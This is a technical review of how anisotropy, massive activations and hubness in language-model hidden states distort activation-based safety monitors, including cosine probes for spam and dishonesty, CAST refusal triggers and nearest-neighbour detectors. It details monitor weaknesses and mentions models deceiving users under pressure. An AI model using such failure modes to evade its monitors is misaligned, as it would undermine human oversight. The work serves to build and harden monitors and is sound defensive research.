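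Machina and Mercer (2024) report in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models are isotropic, and that their final normalization layer learns to make them so. Anisotropy is therefore not universal in transformers, but later measurements limit what this means for monitoring. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) finds Pythia models significantly more anisotropic than state-space models, which process text through a recurrent state instead of attention. Li and Subramani found that in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, a very small number of principal components hold over 90% of the variance, which spreads out again only in the last layers. A monitor in the middle of Pythia therefore works with much the same geometry as one in Qwen2.5.

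*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites work by Elhage and colleagues that attributes the alignment of outliers with single coordinates to Adam. Adam is a standard optimizer, an algorithm that updates a model's weights, and it rescales the update of each weight separately. The paper also cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model by Park and colleagues that was trained with a different optimizer and did not develop the usual outliers.

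McClendon and colleagues found in experiments that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, controls the overall scale of activations. The typical activation kept growing when they switched weight decay off near the peak, but fell by 11% over the same period when they left it on, even at a constant learning rate. The massive activation's peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling λ would roughly halve the peak.

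They also found that chance determines which coordinates become massive. Three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds shared none of their top three coordinates. Within one run, the final three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. A list of coordinates to mask therefore does not carry over to a separately trained model, even one with the same architecture and data, but it may remain valid for later checkpoints of the same run.

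These explanations are partly compatible because they concern different properties of the activations. Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine, which rises with any shared offset. The optimizer studies explain why large values fall on single coordinates and how large they become. Self-attention could create a need for a shared direction, and Adam and weight decay could determine its form.

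### Attempts to remove them

Developers have an incentive to remove massive activations because extreme values make it harder to run a model at low numerical precision. Several changes to attention reduce them, including learned bias terms, normalization of queries and keys, and gates that let a head scale down its own output, but the results vary by architecture. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that replace most attention layers with a recurrent version that needs less compute. Output gates on the full-attention layers of these models made massive activations much smaller but did not eliminate them. Qwen3.5 has such gates, which may help explain its low maximum activations.

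Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream serves as both working memory for the layers and the source of the model's prediction. Vemula split the stream into a scratch channel, which layers can write to and erase, and a protected channel, which layers can only add to. The model computes its prediction from the protected channel alone. If the double role causes massive activations, the protected channel should have none.

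The outliers re-formed there. The table shows the models with 290 million parameters. The outlier ratio is the average size of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. First-token concentration is the outlier's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

| Channel used for prediction | Outlier ratio | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
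| Standard, with query and key normalization | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected channel | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected channel, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The sparsity penalty discourages additions to the protected channel. Making the penalty six times stronger also raised the share of layers in which the same coordinate was largest, from 58% to 96%. Vemula concludes that the model depends on the outlier and rebuilds it wherever it reads out its prediction.

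The baseline weakens that conclusion. A concentration of 1.01 means the standard model's largest coordinate was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it was closer to an outlier dimension than to a massive activation. Normalizing queries and keys cut the concentration to 0.13 with almost no change in how well the model predicted text. Models of this size evidently do not need a large first-token outlier in the channel they predict from. Vemula's experiment still shows that a separate prediction channel is not enough to prevent such an outlier.

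Anisotropy also shows little sign of making models worse. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared 21 language models, most of them multilingual. The two families best at transferring skills between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic. Monitors will probably have to handle these massive activations for some time.

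### What happens when a monitor averages tokens

Suppose one coordinate equals 5,000 at the first token and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 at the other 99. The first token alone raises the average over all 100 tokens by 50. Chance variation in that average has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the shift is about 500 times as large.

The shift also depends on the length of the text. For n tokens it is 5,000/n, which is 50 for 100 tokens and 25 for 200. Suppose the vector has another 4,096 coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that tokens are independent. The expected cosine between the averages of two unrelated texts of n tokens is then about

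(5,000/n)² / ((5,000/n)² + 4,096/n)

This cosine is 0.98 for texts of 100 tokens, 0.86 for 1,000 and 0.38 for 10,000, so longer texts look less alike. The constant mean offset that Mitra and Kumar analysed has the opposite effect. Both effects can occur together in a real model, which makes it hard to predict how cosine will change with length.

A constant offset doesn't affect distance because it cancels when one activation is subtracted from another, but 5,000/n cancels only between texts of equal length. In this example, two unrelated texts of 100 tokens are about 9 units apart. If one has 200 tokens instead, they are about 26 units apart, almost entirely because of the one coordinate. A nearest-neighbour monitor would then mostly retrieve texts of similar length.

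A linear probe has a similar problem unless its weight on the coordinate is almost zero. If a probe's weight vector has norm 1 and its weight on the affected coordinate is 0.01, increasing the text length from 100 to 200 tokens lowers its score by 0.25, which is 2.5 times the score's standard deviation among 100-token texts. Training on texts of many lengths should push that weight towards zero, but if harmful examples tend to be longer, the probe may learn to detect text length.

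Holmström and colleagues computed one of their measures, ILO, before and after centering the activations. ILO estimates how thoroughly different languages mix, using each activation's five nearest neighbours by cosine. Centering changed a model's peak score by at most 0.010 with single tokens, but by up to 0.127 with averages over whole sentences, and the largest changes came in the most anisotropic models. Averaging therefore increased the influence of the shared direction, though this test cannot separate massive activations from an ordinary mean offset. The increase made little practical difference, since the centered and uncentered scores ranked the 21 models almost identically.

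### Excluding tokens and choosing layers

The simplest fix is to leave the first token out of the average. This loses almost no information in a model that processes text from left to right, because the first token's activation cannot depend on anything after it. But it may not be enough, because in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break can also have a massive activation, and McClendon and colleagues found that the position of the attention sink varied with the random seed.

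A more reliable rule is to drop every token whose vector is many times longer than the median for that text. Dropping a full stop can lose some information, since its activation may summarize the sentence before it. Masking only the coordinates with massive activations keeps the rest of the vector. Scaling every token's vector to length 1 before averaging over n tokens limits each token's influence to 1/n, but discards differences in length that may be informative. Monitors that use only the last token's activation mostly avoid the problem.

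A designer can also choose a layer with smaller outliers. In Qwen3-4B that means a layer before the seventh, but the property of interest may not be detectable that early. The last layers are another candidate, because Holmström and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity of random pairs dropped sharply in the final two layers of four of their five families.

In models that mix full attention with recurrent layers, Su and colleagues found that activations at the sink token peak immediately before each full-attention layer. When one layer in 12 used full attention, activations in the layers between peaks fell to 5–47% of the neighbouring peaks, depending on the model, so a monitor could read from those layers. When one in three did, activations stayed at 78% or more, leaving few layers with low activations. Qwen3.5, with one in four, is closer to the second case.

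Trained probes that read single tokens can often be used even in affected layers. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance, yet Li and Subramani's linear probes still identified a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with about 96% accuracy.

### Language identity outside the main directions

Holmström and colleagues tested whether the high-variance directions contain the information a monitor needs. They used models from five families, with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. At each layer they trained three linear probes to tell which of ten languages a token came from, so chance accuracy was 0.1. One probe was trained on the full activation, another on the principal components that together account for 98% of the variance, and the third on everything outside those components.

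The full-state probe scored at least 0.96 in every layer of every model. In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the BLOOM models with at least 1.1 billion parameters, the probe on the principal components fell to about 0.09, while the probe on the remaining directions scored 0.96–0.99. OPT and XGLM did not show this pattern at any layer. The smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, showed only a partial drop.

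| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components holding 98% of variance | Lowest accuracy on those components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 of 4,096 | about 0.09 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 of 2,048 | about 0.09 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 of 4,096 | about 0.09 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 of 1,024 | 0.77 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 of 2,048 | close to the full state |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 of 4,096 | close to the full state |

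(The cosines and component counts are for one layer of each model, the one where its languages overlap most.)

OPT-6.7B has the same average cosine as Qwen3-8B, but its variance is spread over thousands of components. The failure can therefore be predicted from the number of components but not from the average cosine. The comparison between probes is somewhat unequal, since a probe using two numbers could never separate ten languages as well as one using thousands. But if those two numbers were useful, the probe using them should still have done better than chance, and it did not.

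Massive activations could explain the collapse. If one token in 40 has a value of 5,000 in some coordinate, that coordinate has a variance of about 610,000. Another 4,096 coordinates with a variance of 1 each would add less than 1% to the total. The leading component then mainly separates first tokens from all others, a distinction unrelated to language. Li and Subramani found that the models with large activations in their middle layers were the ones whose variance collapsed to one or two components there.

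A monitor that keeps only the leading components, a common way to save computation, would lose the language signal completely in these layers. One of the measures that Holmström and colleagues tested has this flaw. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each language within the leading components, then counts how many tokens fit another language better than their own. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90, which appears to show that the languages share their representations, but the two components used contained no information about language. XGLM-4.5B scored 0.03 and BLOOM-7.1B scored 0.79, although XGLM-4.5B transfers skills between languages almost as well.

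## Detecting spam and dishonesty by cosine similarity to class averages

A monitor for rare misbehaviour has few examples of what it should catch. If a model seldom deceives its users, its developers may have thousands of honest answers on record and only a handful of dishonest ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared several kinds of probe under this condition. (They first presented the work in 2025 as *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*.) The simplest is a cosine probe, which only needs the average activation of each class, ā⁺ for the positive examples and ā⁻ for the negative ones:

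score(x) = cos(x, ā⁺) − cos(x, ā⁻)

### Spam and honesty with 1 to 150 positive examples

For the spam task, the probes use Gemma-2-9b's activations on emails, taken after layer 20. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated this task on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The honesty task uses MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes with neutral questions and then pressures it to answer differently. For this task, the probes use activations from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B during its final answer. Both tasks include only examples where the model knew the right answer, so that a probe has to detect dishonesty rather than ignorance.

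Tyagi and Heimersheim tested cosine probes, linear probes and probes on sparse autoencoder features, each with four ways of combining tokens, as well as an attention probe that learns its own token weights. They used 1 to 150 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all those available (1,750 emails for spam and 340 MASK answers for honesty). With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, but the gain almost vanished with 50 to 150 positives.

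The paper does not establish that the cosine probe is worse than the linear or attention probes. It gives individual probe scores only in plots, its averages cover the best five of 13 probes, and the text never ranks the cosine probe against the others.

Tyagi and Heimersheim had gpt-4o-mini write additional spam, starting from 1 to 10 real emails. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026. Adding more than that made the cosine probes significantly worse, while the benefit to linear probes tapered off. They suggest that the synthetic emails were too alike and moved the class average. They did not try centering or whitening the activations for the cosine probe, and they left mean-difference and LDA probes to future work, so the study does not isolate anisotropy as the cause.

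### Why the cosine probe is a kind of linear probe

If u⁺ and u⁻ are the two class averages scaled to length 1, the score can be rewritten as

score(x) = (x/‖x‖) · (u⁺ − u⁻)

This method is a linear probe on activations scaled to length 1. Unlike a trained linear probe, it ignores the activation's length and takes its weights from two class averages.

Ignoring activation length probably reduces accuracy little. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on length-normalized activations closely matched those trained on raw activations, while probes trained only on length stayed near chance. This held even for Gemma-2-9B, where lengths vary much more than in the Llama and Qwen models. If a cosine probe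 does worse than a trained one, its weights are a more likely reason than its ignoring length.

### What a mean offset does to the score

Suppose the positive class average is (100, 1), the negative class average is (100, −1), and the activation under test is x = (100, 1). The cosine of x with the positive average is 1 and with the negative average is 0.9998, so the score, which is the difference between them, is about 0.0002. Centering subtracts the midpoint (100, 0) from all three vectors. The averages become (0, 1) and (0, −1), x becomes (0, 1), and the score is 2.

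The tiny score still has the right sign, and inputs keep their order, because the offset contributes almost equally to both cosines. When the offset μ is much larger than everything else, the score is approximately

score(x) ≈ 2 e·δ / ‖μ‖²

Here e is the activation's deviation from μ, and δ is half the difference between the class averages, excluding any component along μ. That component changes the length of an average but not its direction, so it drops out unless the activations are centered.

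Dividing by ‖μ‖² makes thresholds hard to reuse across layers. A threshold of 0.0001 catches x in the example. In a layer with an offset of 200 instead of 100, the same deviation scores 0.00005, and the monitor misses it. A threshold of 0, which picks the nearer class average, would work in both layers, but an operator who wants a 1% false-positive rate will usually need a different value. Centering removes the dependence on the offset, but the threshold still needs calibrating for each layer because the centered score also depends on how much unrelated variation the activations contain.

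Low numerical precision can destroy the ranking too. In 16-bit arithmetic, 0.9998 rounds to 1, so both cosines in the example would be equal and the score would be 0. Centering before computing the cosines avoids this.

### What a noisy coordinate does to the ranking

Uneven variance is a more serious problem. Suppose the informative coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and would give an AUROC of 0.92 on its own. Now add 4,000 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 and equal class averages, which keep the length of the activations nearly constant. Then add one coordinate with a standard deviation of 20. It holds about 9% of the total variance, which is typical of the largest coordinate in the models surveyed earlier.

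The noisy coordinate has no true class difference, but suppose sampling error gives it class averages of +1 and −1. The probe then weights it as heavily as the informative coordinate. The gap between the classes is 2 and the noise is √(1 + 400), or about 20, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.1.

| Correction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Centering | 0.53 |
| Standardization | 0.92 |

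As with the mean-difference probe in the first section, centering leaves the noise unchanged, while standardization makes it negligible. Real classes usually differ on many coordinates, so a single noisy coordinate should hurt detection less than it does here.

An error of this size is realistic when positives are scarce. The typical error of a class average on the noisy coordinate is 20/√n, which is 20 for one example, 6.3 for ten and 1.6 for 150. Extra negatives improve only the negative average. With ten positives, going from ten negatives to 1,750 reduces the typical error in the difference between the averages from 8.9 to 6.3, and further negatives cannot reduce it much more. A trained linear probe could use those negatives to learn that the coordinate is noisy, but a cosine probe never looks at the spread of the data. (Mean-difference probes have the same weakness.)

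The example also suggests why synthetic spam might hurt detection. Averaging two hundred variations on ten emails does not remove the peculiarities of those ten, and any pattern the generating model repeats shifts the average further. Such a shift does the most harm along a high-variance direction. It is unknown whether this happened in Gemma, and a lack of variety in the emails could explain the decline even without anisotropy.

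### A refusal trigger with a cosine threshold

Some safety methods use cosine similarity directly to decide when to intervene. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, but adding a refusal vector makes the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposed CAST, which adds the vector only when the prompt meets a condition.

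To represent the condition "harmful", they generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component as the condition vector c. This works if harmfulness is the largest source of variance. In the example above, the first component would instead align with the noisy coordinate, whose variance is 400.

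At run time, CAST compares the activation h with its own projection onto c, and steers if the cosine passes a threshold θ:

cos(h, proj_c h) > θ

The projection always points along c or directly against it, whichever is closer to h, so this cosine equals the absolute value of cos(h, c). The sign is lost. The activation h also still contains the mean offset that Lee and colleagues removed when they computed c. Suppose h has a length of about 100, and that harmful prompts deviate from the mean by +2 along c and harmless ones by −2. The right rule then depends on the offset along c:

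| Offset along c | Score of harmful prompt | Score of harmless prompt | Rule that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | steer above 0.10 |
| −10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | steer below 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | none |

Centering h would therefore disable this trigger unless the developer also switched to the signed cosine. In practice, Lee and colleagues pass the projection through a tanh function, but this does not restore the sign, because reversing h also reverses the projection and leaves the cosine unchanged.

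Lee and colleagues set the trigger by a grid search over the threshold, the layer and the direction of the comparison (above or below θ). They say both directions are needed because layers may represent a condition differently, but an offset that varies between layers would produce the same pattern. The search also partly protects against a bad condition vector, since a layer where c follows irrelevant variance will separate the prompts poorly and the search will choose another. However, they report in their appendix that the results are highly sensitive to these settings.

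*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which builds refusal into a model's weights so that no trigger is needed, later used CAST as a baseline and had to repeat the threshold search for each model. It searched the first 15 layers and chose the threshold by F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on training prompts. On Gemma-3-4B, CAST still refused more than 10% of harmless prompts for most of the harm categories tested. Steering strength also affects refusals, so this result cannot be attributed to the cosine threshold alone.

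### How much centering changes in practice

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured how centering affects averages of activations. They were studying whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features in each training run, which researchers usually test with cosine similarity. They grouped activations into clusters and computed the average cosine similarity between the cluster centres.

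| Model | Before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 6 | 0.362 | 0.002 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.298 | −0.001 |

By the approximation in the first section, a cosine of 0.362 means that the squared length of the offset was a little over half the total variance of the centres. This anisotropy is much weaker than in the worked example, where the offset was 100, or in some Qwen models, where cosines exceed 0.90. The drop to zero is almost automatic for centred data, so it confirms that the offset is gone but not that the remaining angles are informative.

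Brzozowski and Chung consider centering sufficient and object to standardization because it depends on the residual stream's coordinate system, which they regard as arbitrary. The outlier dimensions of real models are a good reason to disagree, because they show that some coordinates do stand out. Brzozowski and Chung also found neither centering nor standardization in the public code for an earlier paper on the autoencoders they examined, although the paper states that the activations were standardized. A developer who adopts a published cosine threshold should therefore check which preprocessing the code applies.

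Centering helped modestly in a study of word associations. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) prompted eight language models to pick the words in a list most closely related to a given word, and to name associations freely. They tried to predict the cosine between two words' hidden states from these answers, from older word vectors and from the other models' hidden states. They estimated the mean for centering from training words only and tested on held-out words.

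| Share of variance predicted (R²) | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all layers | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Average of each setting's best layer | 0.665 | 0.691 |

Centering helped the best layers less than a third as much as it helped layers on average, so it mattered less when the layer was well chosen. Centering also changes the cosines being predicted, so the higher R² means that centered similarities are easier to predict from other evidence about word meaning. That is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test a detector.

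Subtracting a single mean may not be enough when a monitor reads different kinds of input. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied UniAR, a model that produces both text and images. In its middle layers, two random activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if they came from the same modality and 0.65 if one came from text and the other from images. Zeng and colleagues scaled the activations to length 1 and subtracted the overall mean before comparing them. Even so, the mean activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the mean for sad images than to the mean for happy sentences.

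Text and images still partly shared the difference between happy and sad, with a cosine of 0.47 between the text direction and the image direction. A cosine probe built from happy and sad sentences might rank images better than chance, but the gap between text and images could shift all the image scores and make the probe's threshold useless. Subtracting a separate mean for text and for images would remove that shift.

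## Nearest-neighbour search in the hidden states of five language models

A cosine probe reduces each class to one average, so it can miss a class made up of several unrelated kinds of example. A neighbour-based monitor keeps the labelled examples and finds the k closest to each new activation. It can then raise an alarm if enough of those neighbours are harmful, sometimes giving closer ones more weight. It can also ignore the labels and use the distance to the kth neighbour to measure how unusual the input is.

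Both methods assume that close neighbours are similar in some relevant way. But in high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of other points, even when they have little in common with them.

### Measuring hubness

The k-occurrence of a point x, written Nₖ(x), is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has exactly k neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is always k. The usual measure of hubness is the skewness of these counts:

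S = E[(Nₖ − k)³] / σ³

where σ is their standard deviation. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0, and a large positive value means that a few points fill many of the places. Hubs leave fewer places for everyone else, so they come with antihubs, which are in few neighbour lists or none.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of another, by Euclidean distance. The skewness of these counts was 0.1 in three dimensions and 19.2 in 100.

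### Hubs in predictions and in hidden states

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They used 50,000 contexts of 20 words from each of three corpora: Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) and Pile10k (a mixture of sources). They set k to 10 and counted a point as a hub if its k-occurrence was at least 100, ten times the value it would have if neighbour relations were symmetric.

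The first comparison is the one a model makes itself when it predicts the next token. The model takes the dot product of the final activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the results into probabilities. If the distance from a context to a token is defined as 1 minus the token's probability, the context's ten nearest neighbours are the ten most likely next tokens. Hubness was extreme, with a skewness above 40 in every model and corpus, and at least one token was among the top ten for more than 10,000 contexts.

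These hubs are harmless because they are common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, that are often reasonable guesses. On Pile10k, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time otherwise.

A neighbour-based monitor instead compares one context's activation with another's. Nielsen and colleagues made this comparison using the last token's activation in the last layer. The table shows their results for Pile10k. Scaling the activations to length 1 gives the same neighbours as cosine similarity.

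| Model | Skewness | Hubs | Largest k-occurrence | Hubs after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.26 | 292 | 2,723 | 201 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 12.43 | 404 | 887 | 156 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 181 | 700 | 180 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.11 | 85 | 279 | 34 |
| OLMo-7B | 3.55 | 41 | 220 | 41 |

Mistral's skewness was much lower on the other two corpora, at 11.39 and 7.41. (After scaling, the paper lists a skewness of 70.69 for Mistral in all three corpora. That is the value for ten contexts that fill every neighbour list, which is incompatible with the listed maximum k-occurrence of 596, so it is probably a computing error.)

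Nielsen and colleagues call these nuisance hubs because they appear in the neighbourhoods of unrelated contexts. For example, a Pythia hub that cites papers on bin packing was a neighbour of a passage about a communication student in Brazil. They judged whether contexts were related by reading examples, which is a weak test for the last layer, where an activation mainly represents what comes next. One OLMo hub ends in "The", and the three contexts listed as having it as a neighbour end in "for some", "know the" and "the huge". These contexts differ in topic but all need a similar continuation. Many monitors read earlier layers, which the study did not cover.

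The model's own probability measure cannot replace Euclidean distance here. When Nielsen and colleagues applied it to pairs of contexts in OPT, nine contexts were nearest neighbours of almost all 50,000 contexts. Each context had a probability near 1 with itself and near 0 with every other context, so the software was probably choosing neighbours from among ties.

### Three possible causes

The first possible cause is concentration of distances. As independent coordinates are added, the typical distance between two points grows but its spread stays about the same, so all distances become nearly equal in relative terms. A small head start can then decide which points are nearest. For a random query q with mean μ and covariance Σ, the average squared distance to a stored activation x is

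E‖q − x‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + tr Σ

Stored activations near the mean are therefore closer, on average, to every query. Suppose a bank contains 50,000 activations with 4,096 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Two random activations are about 90.5 apart, with a standard deviation of 1.0. A typical activation lies 64 from the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.7. An activation two standard deviations closer, at 62.6, would appear in the ten-nearest-neighbour lists of about 90 others, while a typical activation would appear in fewer than one list on average. These data have no mean offset and equal variance in every direction, so hubs can form without anisotropy.

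The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so their intrinsic dimension (the number of dimensions needed to describe them) is smaller than their number of coordinates. Across 50 datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates. The number of coordinates also can't explain how Pythia's hub count changed during training, because the architecture stayed the same. The model had no hubs on Pile10k after 512 steps, 77 after 4,000, 484 after 64,000 and 404 at the end.

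A mean offset is a separate cause. It cancels in Euclidean distance, but it gives some stored activations a higher cosine with everything. If m is the average of the queries after scaling each to length 1, then

average of cos(q, x) over all queries = ‖m‖ cos(x, m)

When m is large, the stored activations best aligned with it have an advantage as nearest neighbours, but when m is zero, none does. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) likewise derives that central points can remain hubs under cosine similarity. In *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026), the average query on a single topic had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.96 with the average of all queries, depending on the text encoder. A stored item close to one topic's average therefore tends to be close to other topics' averages, though the paper does not claim that this alignment is the only cause of hubs.

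Cosine similarity produces few hubs when the data has no mean offset. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) simulated high-dimensional normal data and scaled every point to length 1, which reduced the skewness, a measure of hubness, from 11.62 to 0.37. After the same scaling, the five language models still had 34 to 201 hubs on Pile10k. A mean offset or clusters in the data could explain these hubs.

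Dominant high-variance coordinates have the opposite effect. If one coordinate accounts for nearly all of the distance between activations, they are effectively points on a line, and each can be among the ten nearest neighbours of at most 20 others, ten on each side. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* also argues from theory that hubs are harder to sustain when variance is more uneven. But even when skewness is low, a monitor may not retrieve useful examples, because the neighbours may match only on the dominant coordinate.

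Nielsen and colleagues show that hubs exist and that the distances between contexts have a gap near zero, which they treat as evidence of concentration. On Bookcorpus, all of Pythia's distances exceed 15 and only two are below 20. They note that the distances are less tightly bunched than in theoretical examples. Finding hubs and concentration together does not prove that one causes the other, and when they compared vocabulary vectors, three of the models had hubs without this gap. They did not subtract the mean or standardize the coordinates, so the contribution of anisotropy remains unknown.

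### What hubs would do to a monitor

We can only infer how hubs would affect a monitor, because Nielsen and colleagues did not test one. A harmful stored example that is a hub would be a neighbour of many harmless inputs and would cause false alarms. Suppose Mistral's largest hub on Pile10k were labelled harmful, and the monitor raised an alarm whenever any of an input's ten nearest neighbours was harmful. That one example would make the monitor flag 5.4% of the contexts, compared with 0.4% for OLMo's largest hub.

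A majority vote offers some protection, because six of the ten neighbours would have to be harmful. It offers less if several harmful hubs appear together. This is plausible because Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs in high-dimensional random data often have other hubs as neighbours.

An antihub, by contrast, is a harmful example that is never anyone's neighbour. It would detect nothing, although it would still count towards the size of the bank. Antihubs can be common in text retrieval. *HypRAG* (2026) searched 100,000 passages with 6,980 queries and found that, with one way of forming the vectors, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in a top ten. If each query had returned ten random passages instead, about half of the passages would never have appeared.

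Antihubs can also cause false alarms in a monitor that scores inputs by distance. A harmless input far from the mean is far from every stored example, so it looks abnormal. Radovanović and colleagues found that the gap between the largest and smallest distance to the fifth neighbour grew with dimension even in uniform random data, which have no real outliers.

The best evidence for the false-alarm problem comes from experiments on voting, in which researchers counted how often each stored point was a neighbour of points with a different label, then reduced the votes of the points with the highest counts. This improved accuracy on six datasets, none of which came from a language model.

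### Centering, local scaling and mutual proximity

Centering removes the head start that a mean offset creates under cosine, but it cannot change a Euclidean distance. The other two methods adjust each distance d between x and y using their distances to other points. Local scaling replaces d with

1 − exp(−d² / (σₓσᵧ))

where σₓ is the distance from x to its own kth neighbour. Mutual proximity is the share of other points that are farther than d from both x and y, and 1 minus this share becomes the new distance. Both methods favour pairs that are close by the standards of both members, which counts against a hub because it is close to almost everything.

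Suppose a query is at distance 90 from a hub and 92 from an ordinary stored activation. The hub's tenth neighbour is 80 away from it, and the ordinary activation's is 90 away. For a fixed query, local scaling ranks candidates by d²/σ, where d is the candidate's distance from the query and σ is its distance from its own tenth neighbour. The hub scores 101 and the ordinary activation 94, so the ordinary activation now ranks as nearer. A monitor has to store only one extra number per example, because the query's own σ does not affect the order.

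In *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, Feldbauer and Flexer (2018) tested twelve methods on 50 datasets. They measured how many neighbour relations were mutual, meaning that each point was among the other's ten nearest.

| Method | Mutual neighbour relations | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | baseline |
| Centering | 59% | about the same as the baselines |
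| Mutual proximity | 73% | significantly better than Euclidean distance |
| Local scaling | 74% | significantly better than Euclidean distance and cosine |

Centering helped mainly on text. It probably helped less on other data because those data are clustered, so hubs form near the centre of each cluster and subtracting one overall mean does not remove them. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) also reports that scaling methods outperform centering at matching text with other media.

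On 10,000 points, the full version of mutual proximity took 1,382 seconds on one processor core, compared with 4 seconds for local scaling. A version that assumes normally distributed distances took 8 seconds and was not significantly less accurate. The software package *scikit-hubness* (2019) includes approximations whose running time grows only linearly with the number of points.

Nielsen and Hansen tested corrections on Sentence-BERT, a family of models that represent whole texts as vectors. Their best method replaces each coordinate's values with values from a standard normal distribution in the same order, scales each vector to length 1, and then applies mutual proximity. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, this reduced skewness from 6.6–11.5 to about 2 across four pretrained models. The error rate of a neighbour vote fell by 7–9% (from 29.5% to 27.2% in one model). Accuracy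 barely changed on two datasets where skewness was already about 2.

The first step also removes mean offsets and unequal variances, so, as Nielsen and Hansen acknowledge, some of the gain may come from reducing the influence of outlier dimensions. The step is also awkward to use in a live monitor, which receives one input at a time, because they ranked the test vectors together with the training vectors.

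Mutual proximity alone left some large hubs in 20 Newsgroups, all of them blank documents. Of the 268 blank documents, ten still had k-occurrences above 100, while 191 had a k-occurrence of 0. This is probably because blank documents have identical vectors, so the software kept returning the same ten from a long list of ties. The two-step method removed these hubs, probably because ranking gives tied values an arbitrary order. Deleting duplicates from the bank would be simpler.

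Correcting mild hubness can do harm. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) applied an approximate form of mutual proximity to descriptions of piano performances. In one model, skewness fell from 1.09 to 0.52, but retrieval became less precise for short lists of neighbours. Nielsen and Hansen saw consistent gains only when the initial skewness was above 3. All five language models exceed that level on Pile10k, though OLMo does so only narrowly. Nielsen and colleagues recommend hubness reduction but did not test it on these models.

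A developer can also look for hubs by running held-out harmless traffic through the monitor and counting how often each harmful example appears among the nearest neighbours. *When Global Gating Is Enough* uses a similar count to screen items before they enter a search database. The count should use only harmless traffic, because if attacks were included, an example that matches many of them would also get a high count, and deleting it would lose those detections.

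## Anomaly detectors based on Mahalanobis distance

Most of the monitors in the last two sections need examples of the behaviour they should catch. A developer may have none for a new model, because nobody has yet seen how it misbehaves. An anomaly detector learns only from trusted activations, recorded while the model behaved normally, and flags any new activation that is too far from them.

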